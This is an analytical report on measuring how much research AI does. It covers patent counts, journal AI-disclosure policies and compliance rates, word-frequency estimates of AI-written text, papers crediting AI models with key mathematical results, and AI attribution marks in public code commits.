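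The paper spread quickly. A forum post, *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted, is possibly fraudulent*, lists coverage in *The Atlantic*, *The Wall Street Journal* and the news pages of *Nature*, and support from the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours cited it in a case for expecting human-level AI by 2030. Then someone with expertise in computational materials science noticed serious problems and took them to Acemoglu, who raised them with MIT.

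On 16 May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had asked for the paper to be withdrawn after a confidential review. MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", but it did not publish the details of the review.

This leaves the effect of AI on patenting unknown. MIT found no evidence that the tool failed to raise filings, or that AI doesn't help materials scientists. A forecaster who relied on the 39 per cent figure should return to the estimate they would have made without the paper, not a lower one. The paper did not name the company. If it had, readers could have checked the reported increase independently against the company's published patent applications, though only after a delay.

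Even a sound result would have been hard to interpret, because the number of filings depends on both how many inventions a company makes and what share of them it patents. A laboratory that makes 100 inventions a year and patents half of them files 50 applications. If AI raises its inventions to 150 but it patents only a third, it still files 50, and a before-and-after comparison will show no effect. A comparison can also overstate AI's effect on invention when AI makes applications easier to write. Australians filed 174 per cent more provisional applications without an attorney in the first ten months of 2025 than the average of the previous five years, a rise that Patentology's *Are Patent Offices Being Inundated with Low-Quality AI-Generated ‘Slopplications’?* (2025) links to AI drafting.

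### What companies choose to patent

Economists call the share of inventions that are patented the *propensity to patent*, and it complicated patent statistics long before AI. In his 1990 survey *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators*, the economist Zvi Griliches warned that some inventions cannot be patented, that companies leave many others unpatented, and that patented inventions differ greatly in value. Totals also depend on the patent office. For example, Griliches traced a sharp dip in US grants in 1979 to a shortage of money for printing patents.

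US patent applications fell by 9 per cent in 2025, to their lowest level since 2019 (Davis, 2026, *US Patent Applications Plunge After Years Of Growth*). Few people would conclude that American companies invented 9 per cent less. An analyst at IFI, the patent data company behind the figures, wondered whether companies were relying more on trade secrets or whether the pandemic was still having an effect (Briefly, *IFI Report*).

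AI companies differ so much in how readily they patent their work that a ranking by patents looks nothing like a ranking by model capability. The Japanese group SoftBank files more generative AI patents than anyone else, and Chinese companies and the Chinese Academy of Sciences hold the other four places in the top five, according to IPWatchdog's *China Figures Prominently in WIPO Report Showing Generative AI Patent Activity Tripling* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are outside the top five, although they build some of the most capable models. Google has patented AI research for many years, and WIPO lists its parent company among the first to file patents on AI agents. OpenAI and Anthropic are much younger and had filed far fewer patents by the middle of the decade. Comparing the three companies' patents would show more about their legal strategies than about how much research they do,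 let alone how much of it their AI systems do.

The differences follow from what a patent is worth in each field. A drug company has to sell its molecule, and a chemist who buys the drug can work out the structure and copy it. Without a patent, the company could lose the money it spent on trials. An AI company can use a better training method for years without revealing it, because customers see only the model's answers. If it patented the method, it would have to publish a description good enough for rivals to follow, and would then struggle to prove that a rival was using it inside a private data centre. US courts also refuse patents on abstract ideas, which makes many claims to algorithms risky. A training method may also be out of date before the patent office grants the patent.

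Patents are therefore weakest as evidence about the research that matters most to forecasts of AI progress. If a coding agent at a leading laboratory found a way to train models with half the computing power, the company would most likely keep it secret, so a patent search would not find it.

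## AI disclosure in research papers: the rules and how often they are followed

Unlike patent offices, most leading scientific journals now ask authors whether they used AI. Papers should therefore be a better record than patents, at least for published research, but few authors declare any AI use, and most of those who do say they used it only to help with their writing.

### What the rules require

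The rule against AI authors dates from the months after ChatGPT's release. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023), which advises journal editors, pointed out that an AI tool cannot be accountable for a paper, declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement. Almost all journals have adopted the rule. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* covers 97 neurology journals that mention AI, and all of them bar it from authorship. Author lists, like the lists of inventors on patents, are therefore poor evidence of how much research AI does.

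Authors have to declare AI use elsewhere, and the rules for doing so differ. ICMJE (2026), the medical editors' committee, added a section on AI to its recommendations in January. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* warns that journals may treat nondisclosure as misconduct in some circumstances. Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, sets out its rules in *AI guidance for researchers, editors and reviewers*. The medical publisher BMJ Group does so in *AI use*, and the American Astronomical Society in *Author Guidelines for Use of AI and LLMs in Manuscript Preparation*. The table below gives the policy *Science* announced in November 2023, as described in Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers*. The table also covers arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, and two of the largest machine-learning conferences,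 NeurIPS and ICLR.

| Rule-maker | What authors must declare | Where |
|---|---|---|
| COPE | AI used for writing, images, or collecting and analysing data | Methods or a similar section |
| ICMJE | AI used in producing the submitted work | Cover letter and the relevant part of the paper |
| Springer Nature | AI used in the research or the manuscript, including copy editing | Methods, plus a declaration at the end of the paper |
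| *Science* (2023) | AI used in the research or the writing | Cover letter, acknowledgements and methods, with the full prompt |
| BMJ | AI used in the submitted content or the work behind it | Contributor section, and methods if AI helped with the research |
| AAS | AI used in preparing the manuscript | A disclosure statement |
| arXiv | Significant use, by the standards of the field | In the paper |
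| NeurIPS (2025) | Language models that are an important, original or non-standard part of the core method | In the paper, with a checklist question |
| ICLR (2026) | Any use of a language model | In the paper |

For estimating how much research AI does, the most important difference between disclosure rules is whether they cover the research or only the manuscript. The astronomers' guidelines exclude general use of AI in research, so an astronomer who let a chatbot choose which stars to observe but wrote the paper unaided would have nothing to declare. At the *American Journal of Political Science*, by contrast, *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors* (Reiter and Berinsky, 2026) requires authors to disclose AI tools used in any research behind the paper and to describe the specific tasks. Authors must do this both in the manuscript and in a questionnaire at submission.

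NeurIPS asks about AI use in the research itself and exempts help with writing, editing and formatting. That focus helps with tracking AI's part in AI research, but authors have to judge what counts as "important, original or non-standard". They could reasonably decide not to mention a coding agent that wrote ordinary training code for an experiment they designed. ICLR's broader rule leaves less room for such omissions.

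Many journals also exempt light language editing from disclosure. Matsubara (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* that journals often require disclosure when AI helps to "revise" or "edit" a text but not when it checks grammar and spelling, and that the criteria are unclear. These rules can change quickly. In March 2026, Springer Nature told authors in its *AI guidance for our researchers and communities* that they did not need to declare AI-assisted copy editing, but by November it told them that they should. If disclosures in its journals rise in 2027, some of the increase will come from authors reporting AI copy editing that they were already doing.

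Springer Nature's August 2026 framework (*Springer Nature journal policies*, 2026) sorts AI use into green, amber and red. Green uses, such as polishing language, are supposed to add no new intellectual content, and the framework recommends disclosing them but does not clearly require it. Amber uses, such as recommending a statistical test, must be disclosed. Using a language model for the core reasoning of a study without saying so is red, and forbidden. The line between green and amber is hard to draw for research itself, because the green list also includes "comparing methodological options" and "stress-testing research questions". A researcher who asks a chatbot to choose between two statistical tests could put that in either category.

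Enforcement mostly targets bad output. In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a language model had produced, according to FlowingData (2026). Invented references are the obvious example. An author who checks everything but does not disclose using AI runs little risk of such a ban. He and Bu found two journals with an explicitly open policy. One of them, a journal of medical education, does not ask about AI because its editors cannot screen for it consistently.

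### What authors tell the journals

The best counts come from medical journals that ask every author about AI use. BMJ Group made the question mandatory for submissions in April 2024. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) examines the answers for 25,114 research manuscripts sent to 49 journals between April and November 2024. Authors disclosed AI use in 1,431 of them, or 5.7 per cent. The monthly rate rose from 4.5 per cent in April to 7.3 per cent in October, according to *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (Awesome Capital, 2026).

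The content of these disclosures matters more here than their number. The preprint by AlFayyad and co-authors breaks them down as follows, with some manuscripts possibly appearing in more than one row.

| Disclosed use | Manuscripts | Share of disclosing manuscripts | Share of all manuscripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving the writing | 1,248 | 87% | 5.0% |
| Translation | 107 | 7.5% | 0.4% |
| Generating data and output | 87 | 6.1% | 0.3% |
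| Literature searches | 49 | 3.4% | 0.2% |
| Analysing data | 31 | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| Writing code | 15 | 1.0% | 0.06% |

*Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, a version the team presented at a conference, reports 44 manuscripts in a slightly wider category, "analyzing or collecting data". On either count, very few authors said they had used AI in the research itself. Only one manuscript in about 1,700 came with a statement that AI had written code.

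The share of studies that used AI to write code may be higher than the one in 1,700 that disclosed it. BMJ's policy covers the work behind a manuscript as well as its text, but authors asked about AI on a submission form may think first of using ChatGPT to word the abstract. The researchers suggest that authors may be unsure what they have to declare, or reluctant to declare it. Nearly a third of those who disclosed AI use did not name the tool.

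Declared use of AI for research was more common at 13 JAMA Network journals, which began asking about AI use in August 2023. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, counted 2,257 declarations of AI use among 82,829 manuscripts up to May 2025, or 2.7 per cent. In a longer series, to October 2025, the rate was 3.3 per cent of more than 105,000 manuscripts, rising from 1.7 per cent at the start to 6.0 per cent at the end. About 68 per cent of the declared uses were for language, 7 per cent for developing statistical models and 6 per cent for other data analysis. Together, the two kinds of analysis amount to roughly one manuscript in 220.

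Even these shares are uncertain. In the shorter series, which covers most of the same period, language and editing made up only 50 per cent of the reasons and data analysis nearly 12 per cent. Perlis and colleagues used a language model to sort authors' free-text answers into categories for that series. A change in the categories could shift the figures as much as a change in authors' behaviour.

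In surveys, 28 to 76 per cent of researchers report using AI, far higher than the share of submissions that disclose it. Some of the gap must come from researchers who do not disclose their use, but the two figures also measure different things. A survey may ask whether a researcher uses AI at all, and someone who uses it for one paper in five will say yes. The same person could truthfully leave the disclosure box empty on the other four submissions.

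### What readers can see

Far fewer disclosures appear in published papers. The largest search for them is *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025; published in *PNAS* in 2026), which covered 5,114 highly ranked journals and more than 5.2 million papers. In January 2025, about 70 per cent of the journals had an AI policy. Of these, 3,556 required authors to disclose AI use, 27 prohibited it and 2 allowed it without disclosure. The researchers found no policy at the other 1,529. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure, raising the share that did to about 85 per cent.

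He and Bu obtained the full text of 164,579 papers to see whether authors complied. Of the 75,172 published since the start of 2023, only 76 (about 0.1 per cent) disclosed using AI for writing. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01 per cent in early 2023 to 0.43 per cent in the first quarter of 2025.

Those 76 papers provide no evidence about the use of AI in research itself, because He and Bu excluded statements about it. They first searched each text for the names of AI tools and phrases such as "assisted by", which turned up many papers that described AI as part of their experiments. They then used a language model to keep only statements about help with writing, editing or grammar. A paper would count as having no disclosure if its only mention of AI was a statement in the methods section that a chatbot had written all the analysis code.

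A smaller study, *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals*, found a higher rate, with disclosure statements in 51 of 2,046 empirical papers (2.5 per cent). That is less than half of BMJ's 5.7 per cent, although the fields and periods differ too much for an exact comparison.

A submission form can be expected to yield more disclosures than a published text, because a mandatory question makes the author choose between yes and no, and a false "no" is a lie to the editor. An author can leave a sentence out of the acknowledgements without making any decision, and may not know that the journal wanted one. The answer on a form may also stay with the editors. STM's *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), from the publishers' trade association, treats declarations at submission and in the final publication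 as two separate choices for each publisher. He and Bu found that a few journals ask for disclosure only through the submission system or cover letter, which readers don't see.

At the JAMA Network, manuscripts that editors rejected, or that authors withdrew before review, were more likely to include a declaration of AI use than those that editors accepted or sent back for revision. Disclosure is therefore less common in the published papers than in the submissions. Authors who struggle with English may both use AI more and face rejection more often, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that editors penalize disclosure.

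Finally, a search can miss disclosures because they may appear in different sections of a paper. BMJ asks for them in the contributor section, while He and Bu report disclosures found in the methods and acknowledgements. One editor interviewed for *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* said their journal suggests the methods section, but they had not yet seen a disclosure there.

### Estimating AI text from word counts

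Because so few authors disclose their use of AI, researchers have tried to estimate how common AI writing is from the text of papers. Language models overuse certain words, such as "delve", "pivotal" and "intricate". A sudden rise in these words across a million papers is hard to explain without AI, although one such word doesn't prove that AI helped write a particular paper.

He and Bu's main method comes from Liang and colleagues, whose *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* appeared in 2025. It treats the abstracts of a given group of papers as a mixture of two kinds of text, human and AI-written, each with known word frequencies. If a word appears at rate *h* in human text and rate *a* in AI text, and a share *α* of the mixture comes from AI, the expected rate is

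(1 − α)*h* + α*a*.

If "pivotal" appears in 1 per cent of human abstracts, 10 per cent of AI-written ones and 2.5 per cent of this year's abstracts, then α, the share of this year's abstracts written by AI, is (2.5 − 1)/(10 − 1), or about 17 per cent. The actual method uses all the adjectives in the abstracts and picks the α that makes the observed counts most probable (maximum likelihood estimation).

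Kobak and colleagues (2025) estimate AI use in abstracts without needing to know what AI text looks like. They project word frequencies from before ChatGPT forward and look for words that now appear much more often than expected. If a word should appear in 1 per cent of abstracts but appears in 5 per cent, AI was probably used in at least 4 per cent of them. This is a lower bound because many AI-edited abstracts will not contain the word. The estimate can be wrong if a word becomes more common for another reason, as "pandemic" did in 2020, so they rely on words of style rather than subject.

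With this approach, Kobak and colleagues put the share at about 14 per cent of the 1.5 million biomedical abstracts added to the PubMed database in 2024. Liang and colleagues estimated up to 22 per cent for computer science papers by September 2024, the highest of the fields they studied. Figures from He and Bu imply about 17 per cent across all fields in early 2025. They found the fastest growth in the physical sciences, a category that includes computer science, and in countries where English is not the main language.

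All of these numbers are now old, and newer ones will be harder to get. The method depends on AI text having a recognisable vocabulary, but models change and authors learn to delete telltale words such as "delve". *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Antoniak, 2026) is a more recent study of computer science, prompted by arXiv's decision to stop accepting unpublished review papers in that field because so many contained AI-generated text. It used two detection methods and found a substantial rise in AI-generated text in both reviews and ordinary research papers. The share of AI-generated papers was higher among reviews, but ordinary papers are so much more numerous that almost six times as many of them were AI-generated.

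He and Bu used their estimates to test whether journal policies affect AI writing, and found no sign of an effect. AI's share of the text grew at about the same pace in journals with and without a policy, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. Three other detection methods showed similar trends. This is less of a failure than the study's title suggests, because nearly all of the policies allow AI for writing and ask only for disclosure, so authors had little reason to use it less. He and Bu also did not know when each journal had introduced its policy, and some policies may have been too recent to affect the papers in the sample.

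### What "one in 40" means

The study's best-known result is that only one in 40 papers that use AI discloses it. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) described these as papers "suspected of" using AI writing tools. The study's method cannot identify individual papers, so nobody checked each suspect paper for a disclosure, although that wording suggests somebody did.

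The figure is a ratio of two percentages from different sets of documents. The numerator is the AI share that He and Bu estimated from abstracts, about 17 per cent in the first quarter of 2025. The denominator is the share of full texts that disclosed writing help in the same quarter, 0.43 per cent. The 0.1 per cent in the headline covers more than two years and is not used in the calculation.

Only 4,513 of the full texts date from 2025, so 0.43 per cent is at most about 19 disclosures. With so few, chance alone could put the ratio anywhere from about 25 to 70. Full texts were also easier to obtain from open-access journals. Two-thirds of them came from journals where more than three-quarters of articles are free to read, compared with about a quarter of all papers in the original dataset.

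The top number in the ratio estimates how much of the combined text looks AI-written, which equals the share of papers only if each abstract is entirely human or entirely AI. If authors who used AI kept half of their own wording, the same word counts would correspond to AI use in about 34 per cent of papers, and the ratio would be nearer 80. But the method may also mistake formulaic technical prose, or the English of non-native speakers, for AI text, in which case the true ratio would be lower.

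Not all 40 authors broke a rule. Some published in journals without a policy, and others had used AI only for copy editing that their publisher exempted. The ratio is decent evidence that published disclosures undercount AI-assisted writing by a factor of tens. It should not be used as a multiplier for anything else, especially AI's part in research, which neither number measures.

### Prose and research

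Word counts, like detectors for AI-written patents, measure AI's part in drafting the text, not in the research. He and Bu acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish polishing language from generating substantial text, let alone detect AI's work on experiments or code.

The number of papers is hard to interpret as evidence of how much research AI does. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) attributes part of the increase to AI tools, which made parts of research faster and easier. The increase could mean that scientists do more research, split the same research into more papers, or write up results they would once have left unpublished. On 1 October arXiv tightened its limits on how many papers each author can submit, which will make later figures harder to compare with earlier ones.

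The most useful disclosures for measuring AI R&D automation would come from AI conferences, where many of the people who build these systems publish. But the large counts come from medicine, where a typical author in 2024 used a chatbot to tidy up the English. A count of ICLR's declarations would be more useful, provided it separated AI use for ideas, experiments and code from AI use for prose. It would still cover only the work that laboratories choose to publish.

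## Papers that say what the AI did

In some recent papers, researchers credit an AI system with the main idea. The best-documented cases come from mathematics and theoretical computer science in 2026. These cases are the most direct public evidence of AI's intellectual contribution to research, because the researchers say which steps came from the AI system and which were their own.

### Author lists and contribution statements

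*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives one of the fullest accounts of what the AI did. The paper refutes two long-standing assumptions about how fast a computer can solve certain problems. The first was about 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps, and decades of research had hardly improved on it. The second was about finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of *n* points, which took about *n*³ steps. The new algorithms lower the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

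The paper lists two human authors, Alman and Vassilevska Williams, but they write in the abstract that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the algorithm. A section at the end explains how. An Anthropic employee was using an internal research model to investigate open problems in cryptography. The model's task was to check and improve some cryptographic constructions, but it developed the algorithm instead. It produced 16 million tokens (words or pieces of words) during the session, with no human input. The algorithm adapts a 1982 method for multiplying matrices by skipping operations that the problem does not need. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches using other algebraic identities, and failed.

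Anthropic shared the algorithm with them in September 2026 under a confidentiality agreement and offered them compensation. They simplified and strengthened it, connected it to the two famous problems through methods already in the literature (some from Vassilevska Williams's earlier papers), and worked out further consequences. They used Claude to help write the paper, make the figures and check details. After they finished, an internal Anthropic model verified the main results in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

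Few papers describe AI's part so precisely. But Alman and Vassilevska Williams joined only after the discovery, so their description of the session must be based on what Anthropic told them. They also don't report how many similar sessions produced nothing.

Seven weeks later, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. For decades, computer scientists had looked for a method that finds one without randomness and in time proportional to the network's size. Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra, and described their own part as verifying, simplifying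 and clarifying.

These two papers list five people and no AI as authors, although AI supplied the central idea in both. Because journals ban AI authors, an author count could not have shown AI's contribution.

Other statements are harder to interpret. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) has an "AI methodology" section where the researchers write that they developed the ideas behind two theorems "through discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra". The model may have proposed the decisive step or only commented on the researchers' ideas. The headings also vary, so a search for any one of them would miss the others. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) has an "AI Acknowledgement", and Alman and Vassilevska Williams put their account under "Acknowledgments and Methodology".

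OpenAI's paper on the unit distance problem, a question about points in the plane that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946, lists only "OpenAI" as its author. *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that an earlier post there had named the employees who prompted the model and checked the proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had contributed. Readers can't tell from a company name which work the model did and which the staff did.

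When OpenAI released ten further results in August 2026, it argued in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that claiming human authorship of a wholly AI-generated proof would misrepresent both the AI's contribution and human intellectual work. Its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and took responsibility for their correctness. Mathematicians still accused the company of research misconduct, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026). A spokesperson replied that OpenAI was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians.

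### How common such statements are

The famous cases don't show what ordinary mathematicians do. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) checked every new preprint in classical analysis and representation theory from 14 to 18 September 2026. He read 152 papers and sorted them by what they said about AI.

| Statement in the paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 55.9% |
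| No AI used | 6 | 3.9% |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
| AI used for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |

Of the 61 papers that declared any AI use, 53 (87 per cent) used it for the mathematics itself. In BMJ's 2024 data, 87 per cent of the manuscripts that disclosed AI use used it to improve the writing. The difference is due partly to two years of progress in AI and partly to the different fields, mathematics and medicine.

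The share of these papers that used AI for mathematics is between 35 per cent, if none of the 85 papers without a statement on AI use did, and 91 per cent, if all of them did. De Bie thinks 35 per cent is probably too low. The share would be 79 per cent if the papers without a statement used AI as often as the others, but authors who use AI heavily may be more or less likely to write a statement. The sample also covers only one week in two fields.

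For all 152 papers, De Bie emailed the authors to ask for a statement of what the AI did, or a better one, and received 33 replies. Several authors promised to add one. Others refused to name the model they had used, which makes their statements less useful to a forecaster who wants to know when models became capable of a given kind of work. He recommends that authors name the model, the theorem or section it helped with, and whether they used it to explore, prove or review. They should also disclose money or early access from an AI company, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams did.

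### The list of Erdős problems

Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which range from easy to extremely hard. The mathematician Thomas Bloom started collecting them in 2023 on a website, erdosproblems.com, whose code he wrote with ChatGPT, according to Quanta Magazine. Because the site gives each problem a number and a status, it became a natural place to record which ones AI had solved.

The mathematician Terence Tao started a public page that tracks AI's contributions to these problems. In early 2026 it separated AI-generated solutions from human-AI collaborations, literature searches, and translations of known proofs into Lean. It also distinguished full solutions from partial and incorrect ones, and recorded whether anyone had later found a similar result in older work. Mathematicians discuss proposed solutions publicly on Bloom's site, and some solutions come with a Lean proof.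 Even a Lean proof needs some human checking, because if someone mistranslates the problem into code, the program will verify the answer to a different question.

Without these categories, the total is misleading. Early in 2026, Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems to "solved" status since October 2025, but that most of this help was literature search. For example, the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke used ChatGPT to find forgotten solutions to nine problems and partial solutions to 11 more. Finding an old proof can save a researcher months of work, but it adds no new mathematics.

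The page also warned that a problem the site lists as open may have been solved long ago in a paper that nobody connected to it, and that some problem statements contain mistakes that allow a trivial answer. It added that the problems differ so much in difficulty that a count of solutions is a poor measure of ability, and that people seldom report the problems on which AI failed.

At the time, the solutions that AI systems found without human help were mostly short and used standard techniques. By May, OpenAI had posted its paper on the unit distance problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. A count of solved problems would barely show that change, since a famous problem adds one to the total, just like an easy one.

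### Successes and failures

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. There are almost two manuscripts for every problem, so counting papers would overstate how many problems the model solved or made progress on.

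TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI also disclosed having given the model about 4,000 problems. The model therefore made progress on about 9 per cent of them. Without the total, readers could not have told whether the success rate was 9 per cent or 90 per cent. A low rate can still be impressive if the problems are hard and attempts take little time and money, but a researcher who gives the model one particular problem will usually not get an answer. The 9 per cent also includes partial progress, and it depends on how hard the problems OpenAI chose were.

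Nine mathematicians had asked for this kind of information a week earlier. They formed the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) after OpenAI approached some of them about an advisory board, but they operate independently and take no payment. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) draws on more than 600 replies from the mathematical community. It recommends that, for every result, companies publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It also recommends that companies releasing many results together explain how they chose the problems and state how many of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve.

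OpenAI followed this advice only in part. TechSpot found summaries of the model's reasoning for just 10 results. The company also rejected the group's request to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts in less than a day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). That is 0.4 per cent of the total, but it reflects only the errors found in the first day. The Xena Project reported in November 2026, in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, that about 45 per cent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check; mathematicians have to check the rest.

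A better way to measure the success rate is for someone other than the AI company to choose the problems beforehand. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) tested several AI systems on ten problems that had come up in mathematicians' own research. It links to the human solutions, the AI solutions, the referees' reports and the logs. For the project's first batch, in February, OpenAI posted its model's attempts at all ten problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Such tests are too small to measure the success rate precisely. If a system solves five problems out of ten, its success rate on similar problems could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 80 per cent.

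Human mathematicians rarely publish their failures either, so there is no human success rate to compare with the model's 9 per cent. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, for example, mention their own unsuccessful attempts only in a footnote.

### A conference for AI authors

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, reversed the usual rule by requiring an AI system as first author. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, the organisers' account (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025), reports 315 submissions, of which 253 were complete. Three language models reviewed each complete submission, human experts also reviewed the 79 with the highest scores, and the organisers accepted 48. All 48 had an AI model as first author only because the rules required it, so counting AI authors there, like counting AI inventors on patents, doesn't show how much of the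 research AI did.

More usefully, the organisers also required human co-authors to grade AI's part in four stages of the work: developing the hypothesis, designing and carrying out the experiments, analysing the results, and writing the paper. Grade A meant that people did at least 95 per cent of the work, B that they did 50 to 95 per cent, C that the AI did 50 to 95 per cent, and D that it did at least 95 per cent.

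AI did most of the work at every stage in 56.7 per cent of the complete submissions and 55.3 per cent of the accepted papers. It did at least 95 per cent of the work at every stage in 23.3 per cent of submissions but 14.9 per cent of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that better work tended to involve more human help. That may be right, but 14.9 per cent is only about seven papers, so the difference could be due to chance.

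In the grades by stage, people did more in forming hypotheses and designing experiments, while AI had more autonomy in analysis and writing. A single grade for the whole paper would have hidden this. But the grades are the co-authors' own estimates, and nobody has defined what 95 per cent of a hypothesis means. The co-authors also had a reason to grade AI's part generously, because the conference wanted work done mainly by AI.

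Much of the work was poor. About 56 per cent of submissions had at least one reference that an automated check could not match to a real publication. Co-authors complained of faulty code, exaggerated findings and unoriginal ideas. These complaints concern the models of 2025, and the mathematical results of 2026 have made the one about originality outdated. The grading scheme is less dated than the findings, and Bianchi and colleagues recommend that journals adopt a similar checklist.

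### Why mathematicians disclose more

Mathematicians take little risk by admitting that AI had the idea, because readers can check a proof without trusting whoever found it. Readers of a clinical study have to trust how the researchers handled the patients and the data, and disclosing that a chatbot did the analysis may give them a reason for doubt. AI results in mathematics also carry prestige, which gives AI companies a motive to publicise them.

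Some mathematicians are pushing for stricter rules. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) calls for journals and conferences to require detailed statements of AI use. He begins with his own, which lists the tasks he gave to GPT-5.6 Sol, even finding words when he could remember only their definitions. According to De Bie, Springer has told the editors of one mathematics journal that it will make AI statements compulsory for new submissions by the end of 2026.

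However, Lean checks only the proof, not who had the idea. A mathematician could take credit for a step that came from a chatbot, and a company could leave out a useful hint from an employee. An outsider would need the prompts and session logs to test a contribution statement. AGMAI's recommendation to publish prompts is therefore especially useful for measuring AI's contribution.

The pattern is hard to generalize to experimental science. In mathematics, a researcher who has an idea and a proof has done most of the work. A chemist with an idea for a drug still faces years of laboratory tests and clinical trials, so AI can supply the main idea yet speed up the project only slightly. Agents4Science offers little evidence on such work because it excluded papers that relied substantially on laboratory experiments done by people.

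AI research is closer to mathematics in some ways. Most of it happens on computers, so an AI agent can in principle carry out every stage, and researchers can often score the result automatically, for example by measuring a trained model's accuracy. About 64 per cent of the complete submissions to Agents4Science were on AI and machine learning. But an improvement that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Only a few organisations have enough computing power to find out, and there is no equivalent of Lean that can settle the question with much less.

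An important idea may also save very little time. For a list of a billion numbers, lowering the exponent for 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992 removes less than 2 per cent of the steps, and the extra work in a more complicated algorithm could easily cancel that out. A modest change to how a company trains its models could matter far more to the pace of AI research. Anthropic's staff can look for such changes with the kind of internal model that found the 3SUM algorithm, but they don't have to publish a contribution statement when it finds one.

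## Counting AI contributions in public code

Many coding agents add a mark to the code history by default, so programmers often don't have to decide to disclose their use of AI, as mathematicians do. Analysts can therefore count AI's marks in millions of commits, most of them on GitHub, the largest website for hosting open-source projects. Published figures for AI's share in 2026 range from under 1 per cent to more than 70 per cent, mainly because analysts looked for different marks, in different projects, and counted different things.

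### What each mark proves

The clearest sign that an AI agent wrote a commit is the agent's name in the author field. GitHub's Copilot agent and Cognition's Devin agent often commit from their own accounts, so a commit from one of these accounts almost certainly came from the agent. A person may still have planned the work or told the agent what to fix.

Most people run agents under their own names, so a search for agent accounts misses their commits. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched a collection of more than 180 million repositories. In the October 2025 snapshot, they found 850,157 commits with some mark of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Only 28,154 of them, or 3.3 per cent, listed Claude's own account as the author. Aider, an open-source agent, marks its commits by adding "(aider)" to the developer's name.

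Nearly all the other Claude Code commits had a "Co-authored-by" trailer or a line such as "Generated with Claude Code" in the message. Tools insert the same text every time, so it shows that the tool took part in the commit but not whether it wrote all of it or only fixed a typo. Developers are more guarded when they choose their own words. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) reports that most developers in its data acknowledged AI tools in some way, but very few explicitly credited them with writing code. It also reports large differences between tools.

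AI-assisted commits can easily lack a trailer. Claude Code lets users replace its trailer with any text, and Cursor, an AI code editor, lets users and administrators turn its trailer off (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Agent or Human?*). Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code added a setting for AI co-author trailers in February 2026, off by default (*The Invisible Agent Problem* describes the options). According to Horikawa and colleagues, the default for crediting Copilot changed in three consecutive releases. Such a change can raise or lower the share of commits marked as AI-assisted within weeks, even if nobody works differently.

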